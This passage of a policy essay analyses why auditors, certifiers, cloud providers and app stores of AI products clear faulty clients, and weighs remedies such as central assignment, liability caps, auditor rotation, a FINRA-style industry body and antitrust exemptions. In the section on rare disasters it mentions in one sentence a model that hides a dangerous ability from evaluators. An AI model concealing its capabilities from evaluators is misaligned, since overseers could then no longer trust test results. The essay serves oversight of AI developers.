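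But claims from the same audit share the same staff, methods, deadline and client, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Statisticians usually allow for this by dividing the number of claims by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims from each audit and *ρ* runs from 0 if the claims in an audit are unrelated to 1 if they are always all true or all false. If *ρ* is 0.3, the 60 claims provide only about as much information as 16 independent ones, and the chance of finding no false claim rises to roughly 44%.

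Checking 20 claims per audit would raise the equivalent number only from 16 to 18. It is therefore better to check a few claims from every audit than many from one, and to choose claims that different people tested in different ways. The tester should also record how serious each error is, because a wrong headcount doesn't necessarily make the whole clearance false.

Checking claims can't reveal what an auditor left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests inspecting random samples of a developer's logs, accounting for its computing power to reveal any models it didn't mention, and paying whistleblowers.

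### Rare disasters

A tester can learn almost nothing about the risk of catastrophe from incident counts. If 20 developers operated for five years without a catastrophe, the true risk could still be as high as 3% per developer per year. If lax auditing raised that risk from 0.1% to 0.5%, the expected number of catastrophes over the same period would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and the most likely outcome would still be none.

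Near misses happen more often and planted faults can be arranged, so they are the best substitutes. They may still measure the wrong skill. An evaluator that is good at catching invented answers could be bad at catching a model that hides a dangerous ability. A tester who combines both skills in one score could report an improvement when the larger risk has grown.

### What AI gatekeepers publish

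Apple publishes much more data than most intermediaries. It releases an annual report and, as EU law requires, a separate report on illegal content. The latest cited here, Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), covers the first half of 2025. The annual report shows that Apple approved 387,087 submissions it had earlier rejected and removed 360 apps for breaking its rule on sexual content. The number of removals is the closest Apple comes to counting the nudify apps it wrongly approved, but a higher number could mean either weaker review or a more thorough search afterwards.

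Outsiders can learn much less about frontier auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers and evaluators usually work under confidential contracts and sometimes don't disclose who the evaluator was, although OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements. Under a new standard called AEF-1, evaluators should disclose their identity, the scope of their work, and any limits on their access or on what they may publish. The Canadian government's AI Safety Institute wants evaluators to share enough for others to repeat their tests where feasible (ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*). These disclosures would help someone judge a single evaluation but wouldn't show how many clients an evaluator turned away or lost. Illinois also won't require developers to disclose that an earlier auditor left.

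Insurers' loss ratios and the little data that cloud providers publish don't show how many AI clients they refused. Before accepting a certificate, a large customer could ask the certifier for figures like these, starting with how many products it assessed last year and how many it refused. A certifier with 50 clients should be able to provide them easily.

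## Choosing and combining remedies

Catching a lenient gatekeeper does not by itself give it a reason to change. In the refusal formula, a gatekeeper refuses a faulty client when *s* × *F* < *p* × *d* × (*R* + *L*). A remedy can make it harder for the client to find approval elsewhere (*s*), make each client less valuable (*F*), expose more false clearances (*d*), or raise what the gatekeeper loses in reputation and liability when one is found (*R* + *L*).

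### Making it harder to shop

Under central assignment, a third party decides which gatekeeper checks which client, so a client gains nothing by looking for a lenient one. This worked in Gujarat when combined with fixed pay and back-checks. The United States nearly tried it for credit ratings.

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's amendment to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the 2008 crisis. The amendment would have created a board under the SEC, made up mostly of investors, to choose the credit rating agency that gave each structured product its first rating. The board could have assigned agencies at random or given more work to the accurate ones. The bank selling the product would still have paid for the rating, and it could have bought further ratings from agencies it chose.

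House and Senate negotiators replaced the amendment with a study. The SEC had two years to examine the idea and then had to create an assignment system if it judged one "necessary or appropriate". Its staff reported in December 2012, setting out arguments on both sides and recommending a round-table discussion. The SEC held it in May 2013 but has never adopted an assignment rule.

The large agencies opposed the idea, but some of the objections were reasonable. Investors might have thought the government vouched for an assigned agency's ratings. Weak agencies would have received work they could not have won. A board that wanted to reward accuracy might have waited years for enough defaults to measure it. The wording of the law probably mattered at least as much, because it set a deadline for the study but not for a rule.

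Central assignment can still fail if the assigner sets auditors' fees too low. In England, Public Sector Audit Appointments chooses the auditors for nearly all councils and sets the fees. An official review by Tony Redmond found in 2020 that these fees were at least 25% too low for the work required. For the 2022/23 accounts, only about 1% of councils and similar bodies had an audit opinion by the deadline. Low fees were one cause, because they made it harder to keep auditors in the market. Frontier AI already has few qualified auditors, so an assigner that underpaid them could soon run out of auditors to assign.

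Disclosure is a cheaper remedy. The European Union makes rating agencies disclose every borrower or product they have reviewed for a preliminary rating, even if the issuer then hires another agency. An AI certifier could publish a similar list, and a developer could have to report that it had dismissed an auditor and why. Clients could get around these rules by asking for an informal opinion before applying. Disclosure would also hurt clients refused by mistake, who should at least be able to publish a reply. And it does little when buyers want a certificate only to satisfy a rule, as may have been the case for many clients of BF Borgers.

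A common legal minimum lowers the chance that each rival approves a faulty product. In the worked example with four rivals, that chance has to fall from 20% to about 7% before a gatekeeper gains by refusing. A measurable requirement, such as a maximum rate of invented answers, could achieve this, but a duty to manage risk "adequately" probably could not, because each gatekeeper would interpret it differently. However, developers may do no more than a precise minimum requires, and AI changes quickly enough to make it obsolete.

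A government could also limit the number of licences, since the certifier in the example refuses to clear the product when it has one rival but clears it when it has four. Evidence from banking gives this some support. In 1990 the economist Michael Keeley found that American banks with more market power held more capital and had a lower risk of default. But clients would probably pay more and wait longer, and each licensed verifier would be harder to close. Limiting licences is a poor substitute for assignment, which removes the gain from shopping around however many gatekeepers there are.

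### Making each client matter less

If all developers paid into one fund and the fund paid the auditors, no auditor would depend on payments from a particular developer. But pooling changes little if developers still choose their auditors, because an auditor's income would still depend on being chosen. It also fails if a developer can stop contributing. Pooled fees therefore work best when audits are compulsory and a central body assigns the auditors.

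A cap on income from one client is simpler. Under EU law, an auditor that earns more than 15% of its fees from one listed company for three years running must discuss the threat to its independence with the company's audit committee. If the share stays that high, the auditor can remain for at most two more years. An AI auditor would need at least seven equally valuable clients to stay below 15%, and the White House accord includes only six companies.

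A cap would therefore push frontier audits towards large accounting firms, which have other income but often want to sell consulting too. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, barred auditors from selling bookkeeping, systems design and several other services to companies they audit. As Langenbucher notes, it also moved control over the auditor from managers to the audit committee. These changes arrived together with public inspection, so it is hard to say how much the consulting ban improved audits, and research on consulting fees was already mixed. A stronger argument for a ban in AI, which doesn't depend on this research, is that an auditor that helped design a developer's safeguards would be judging its own work.

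The ban still lets auditors sell consulting to companies they don't audit. A firm that hopes to win a developer's consulting contract next year therefore has a reason to be lenient in this year's audit. A waiting period of two or three years after the audit would reduce this incentive.

Auditor rotation has a more disappointing record. Sarbanes-Oxley made the partner in charge of an audit step aside after five years but let the company keep the same firm. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2003 that most large accounting firms expected first-year audit costs to rise by more than 20% if companies had to change firms. The EU has required listed companies to change firms since 2016, normally after ten years, though member states can allow up to 20 if the company invites competing bids.

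Italy has required companies to rotate audit firms since 1975. Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that new Italian auditors worked about 17% more hours in their first year than auditors did in later years. They found no evidence that firm rotation improved audits, and some evidence that accounts were less reliable in the first three years after a change. Partner rotation looks somewhat better. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017) found that American companies discovered and corrected more old errors after a new partner took over, although new errors did not become less common.

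The EU also tried rotation for rating agencies. Since 2013, issuers of re-securitisations (structured products built from other structured products) have generally had to change agencies after four years. The market for these products had almost disappeared after the crisis, so there is hardly any evidence on whether the rule works.

The refusal formula suggests why rotation has a limited effect. Suppose the client in the worked example pays its auditor $2 million a year for five years and then has to change auditors. With four rivals, clearing the faulty product is more profitable for the auditor than refusing in the first three years. Refusing is more profitable only in the last two, when the auditor has at most $4 million left to lose. A rule that stopped the client from dismissing its auditor during the five years would do more, because an honest report would then cost the auditor nothing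 in any year.

### Finding more false clearances

Back-checks need someone competent to do them. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine auditing regimes, from aircraft certification to cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where failures could be severe, evidence was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private firms could do the governance and security audits, as well as the tests that need only ordinary access.

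Their study describes who audits each industry but does not measure how well the audits work, so it is much weaker evidence than an experiment like Gujarat's. Their reasoning still fits AI well, because a developer is unlikely to show its most sensitive information to several competing audit firms. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. At $300,000 each, 300 specialists would cost $90 million a year, which is a lot for an inspectorate but very little compared with what frontier developers spend.

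A government institute doesn't depend on fees, but it can lose its budget, its access or its leaders. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) resigned in July after about three months, and that the centre had apparently lost influence because of power struggles in the administration. A levy on developers and a legal right to inspect them would make an institute harder to weaken, though a hostile government could still appoint a director who did very little.

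Inspectors also need someone to act on what they find. Miranda Bogen of the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, including a duty to fix deficiencies (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). BF Borgers is a good example of what happens when no one acts on inspectors' findings.

Langenbucher proposes that AI gatekeepers publish their testing methods and standards, along with a short certificate or score for each client. Buyers and competing auditors could then recognise an easy test, while the client's secrets would stay private. However, gatekeepers would gain less from inventing a better method, and methods may become standard before they are mature. Developers could also train a model to pass a published test, so gatekeepers should keep some of the questions secret even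 when they publish the method.

### Raising the penalty

Losing its licence can put a gatekeeper out of business, so regulators are slow to take the licence away. Smaller penalties are easier to use. A regulator could stop a verifier from taking new clients for a year, or require a second firm to approve its reports, without leaving existing clients with no verifier.

Civil liability doesn't depend on a regulator's willingness to act. A victim suing for negligence has to prove that the gatekeeper was careless, whereas strict liability makes the gatekeeper pay even if it was careful. Frank Partnoy, a law professor, proposed a modified form of strict liability for gatekeepers whose clients commit securities fraud, under which courts would no longer have to decide what a reasonable auditor would have done. Under the proposal, a gatekeeper could limit its share to a disclosed percentage of what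 the client owed.

John Coffee, another law professor, worried that a single fraud could destroy an accounting firm, since investors' losses can be many times the audit fee and insurers may not cover them. He proposed strict liability, with damages capped at a multiple of the client's annual fees, such as ten. The cap keeps the gatekeeper in business, but it can make the penalty too small. With fees of $2 million a year, the certifier in the worked example would owe at most $20 million, which is the liability it already faces. Strict liability would make it certain to pay after harm occurs, but this raises the expected cost of clearing the product only from $2.5 million to $3 million, which is still cheaper than refusing, at $5.9 million.

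Assaf Hamdani objects that strict liability could leave a gatekeeper with the worst clients. A gatekeeper that can't tell honest clients from dishonest ones has to charge them all for the average risk. Suppose 10 of a certifier's 100 clients have faults it can't detect, and each of those 10 costs it an expected $5 million in damages. The certifier has to add $500,000 to every client's fee. If half of the 90 sound clients then go without a certificate, the extra charge rises to about $909,000, and more of them may leave. This problem is serious for voluntary certificates and smaller for compulsory audits, although the extra cost could still keep some honest firms out of the market.

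Langenbucher argues that the usual objections to strict liability are stronger for AI than for finance. Accountants roughly agree on what makes an error "material", but experts disagree about what makes an AI system "fair" or "explainable". An AI auditor often sees only part of the system, so it may not be the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost. The public is still likely to read its certificate as approval of the whole product. Unpredictable lawsuits would make insurance expensive and lead nervous gatekeepers to recommend precautions that aren't worth their cost. Langenbucher prefers accreditation, independence rules and better governance on both sides.

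These lawsuits can be unpredictable, as a European scandal shows. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality controls. French and German courts reached opposite conclusions about TÜV's liability for the same conduct under the same EU directive. French courts held TÜV liable for insufficient diligence, while Germany's highest civil court decided that it had met its obligations and could rely on the manufacturer's documents.

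Langenbucher's case is persuasive for broad judgments, such as whether a developer manages catastrophic risk adequately, but much less persuasive for plain statements of fact. If a certifier reports running 5,000 tests but ran 500, a court doesn't need a settled definition of fairness to find the report false. A sensible compromise would be strict liability for false statements about what the gatekeeper did, and liability for negligence in the conclusions it drew.

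The history of credit ratings supports some caution about going further. Dodd-Frank exposed rating agencies to liability as experts if a bond's prospectus quoted their ratings. In July 2010 the agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required ratings in the prospectuses of many bonds backed by loans, so sales of those bonds stalled until the SEC promised, within days, not to enforce the requirement. The agencies continued to sell ratings and avoided the new liability.

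Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found that after Dodd-Frank, credit rating agencies gave companies lower ratings and issued more false warnings of default. Markets also reacted less to their downgrades. The threat of punishment seems to have made the agencies more cautious without making them more accurate.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

Gatekeepers can also raise standards together, for example by reporting refusals to each other, as notified bodies in Europe must, or by using a common test. This lowers *s* and doesn't always require a new law. It also spreads mistakes, because a client that one gatekeeper wrongly refuses may then be refused by all the others.

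Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious arrangement on 14 July 2026. It is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. According to Kahn, leading AI companies would pay for the new body, and its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could make them compulsory for any model on sale in the United States.

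Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called it thoughtful. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency able to block a model's release from the first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

The government half of the plan then stalled. The White House had drafted an executive order, but the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new rules, according to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in late September that the three companies now intended to set up the body without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents,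 and would certify outside auditors. The plan did not yet include a way to enforce any of this, and the working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself.

FINRA's record is not very encouraging. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find an occasional fine cheaper than full compliance. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none. A consultancy that advises on securities lawsuits counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label (Kahn). But the SEC at least oversees FINRA, and a broker can't resign from FINRA and continue selling shares to the public.

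The AI companies' version would have neither safeguard. If the three founders contributed equally, one that left after a bad result would take a third of the budget with it. The body could withdraw certification from lenient auditors, which would make it harder for companies to shop for one, but the companies would be paying the organisation that decides who may audit them. The plan would be much more convincing with compulsory membership, a majority of independent directors and a public regulator that could overrule the body.

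### Antitrust limits on joint refusals

American antitrust law usually allows a cloud provider to refuse a client on its own. But if three providers agree to refuse the same client, the agreement may be an illegal boycott, because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically (*per se*) and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs their effects on competition.

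The Supreme Court considered a very similar arrangement in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). A trade association tested gas burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant, whose burner had failed twice, alleged that its competitors influenced the tests and that gas companies had agreed not to supply gas to burners without the seal. The Court treated the alleged agreement as a boycott and let the case proceed. Later decisions condemn fewer boycotts automatically, but an AI developer shut out by a group of certifiers and cloud firms could make much the same complaint.

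A good motive is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a special exemption for AI safety but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One argued that the 1978 ruling may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all.

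Gatekeepers run less legal risk by sharing facts about clients than by agreeing on whether to accept them. In 1925 the US Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information about customers who abused their contracts, since each maker could still decide for itself whether to sell. A list of AI clients with unresolved faults could work the same way. It should state what the gatekeeper found and leave out prices. Clients should be able to correct errors, and every gatekeeper should remain free to accept any client on the list.

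Uncertainty about antitrust law is enough to discourage even harmless cooperation, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people who helped develop a bill on the subject. In 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and official advice on a particular plan can take months. A September 2026 lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). But the lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than this debate suggests.

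Congress can permit an agreement that antitrust law would otherwise forbid, as it did for sharing cybersecurity information in 2015. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let private organisations agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI, under these conditions:

- The agreement's exclusive purpose is to reduce one of six listed security risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.
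- The organisations first send the Justice Department a written notice that describes the risk and the restriction.
- If someone sues, they have to prove that they acted in good faith and for that purpose.

The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

Read literally, the bill's clause on delays and restrictions would cover an agreement among three cloud providers not to host a model capable of designing a biological weapon. The bill says its separate clause on sharing information does not permit boycotts, but it attaches no such limit to the clause on delays and restrictions. However, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office lists boycotts among the things that would stay illegal. Congress should settle whether the clause permits boycotts before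 gatekeepers rely on it. Either way, the bill wouldn't protect a joint refusal over voice-cloning scams or fake nude images, because neither is a listed risk.

Its prospects look poor. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) page lists nothing after the bill's introduction on 23 July, and the bill faces the same deadline as the FRONTIER Act. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission has questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration has called a broader exemption "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from rivals. That suspicion is reasonable when AI developers agree among themselves to slow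 down. It applies less to certifiers or cloud firms that refuse a developer's product, unless they own part of a competitor, as several cloud firms do.

### The four-rival example again

The table shows what happens in the earlier example of the voice agent and the certifier with four rivals if the government doubles the liability, assigns certifiers centrally, or does both. Liability is assumed to make up $20 million of the $100 million at stake. Where the certificate is optional, a refused client is assumed to have a 30% chance of going without one.

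| Remedy | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of clearing | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.9m | $2.5m | Clear |
| Doubled liability | $5.9m | $3.0m | Clear |
| Central assignment, compulsory certificate | $0 | $2.5m | Refuse |
| Both, compulsory certificate | $0 | $3.0m | Refuse |
| Central assignment, optional certificate | $3.0m | $2.5m | Clear |
| Both, optional certificate | $3.0m | $3.0m | Equal |

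Doubling liability never changes the decision on its own. Without central assignment, liability would have to rise almost eightfold, to about $156 million, and the certifier would need enough money to pay it. Central assignment alone changes the decision if the client must have a certificate. If the certificate is optional, assignment has to be combined with higher liability, and even doubling liability only makes the two costs equal.

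The table covers a certifier that already knows about the fault. An assigned certifier on a flat fee can save money by never looking for it, and good work no longer wins it clients, so its reputation may be worth less. Assignment therefore needs back-checks. Suppose an inspector back-checks one clearance in five and recognises every false one it checks, and each detection costs the certifier $25 million. The expected cost of clearing the voice agent is then about $7.5 million, so the certifier refuses even without central assignment. If the inspector recognises only half of the false clearances it checks, the expected cost falls to $5 million and the certifier clears the product again. With compulsory certificates and central assignment, the certifier would refuse even under this weaker inspection.

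### Matching remedies to intermediaries

For auditors and certifiers, remedies should first address who chooses and pays them. App stores and payment firms need a stronger reason to look for harm or to treat people fairly. A cloud provider's largest clients are worth more to it than any plausible fine, so the law has to require all providers to refuse service in the same circumstances.

| Intermediary | Main remedy | What it needs as well | How it could still fail |
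|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors of frontier developers | Central assignment of compulsory audits, paid from pooled fees | Back-checks by a public institute with full access to models | Too few qualified auditors, or an assigner that underpays them |
| Certifiers of other AI products | Public record of refusals and a common measurable test | Large buyers and insurers that retest some products | Clients go without a certificate or train for the test |
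| Insurers | Compulsory cover with minimum safety conditions | Government oversight of losses too large to insure | Insurers relax their checks when competition cuts prices |
| Cloud providers | Legal ban on hosting frontier training runs without an audit | Shared reporting of large workloads, and outside checks on providers that own developers | Developers use their own or foreign data centres |
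| App stores | Liability for harmful apps that a reasonable search would find | Repeated public tests with fixed search terms | Stores remove legitimate apps, or developers move to websites |
| Model marketplaces | Direct legal limits on harmful models, whichever site hosts them | Shared digital fingerprints of removed files | Users alter the files or exchange them privately |
| Payment firms | Shared lists of merchants that sell illegal services | Published reasons and a right of appeal | Small legal sellers lose service while large clients keep it |
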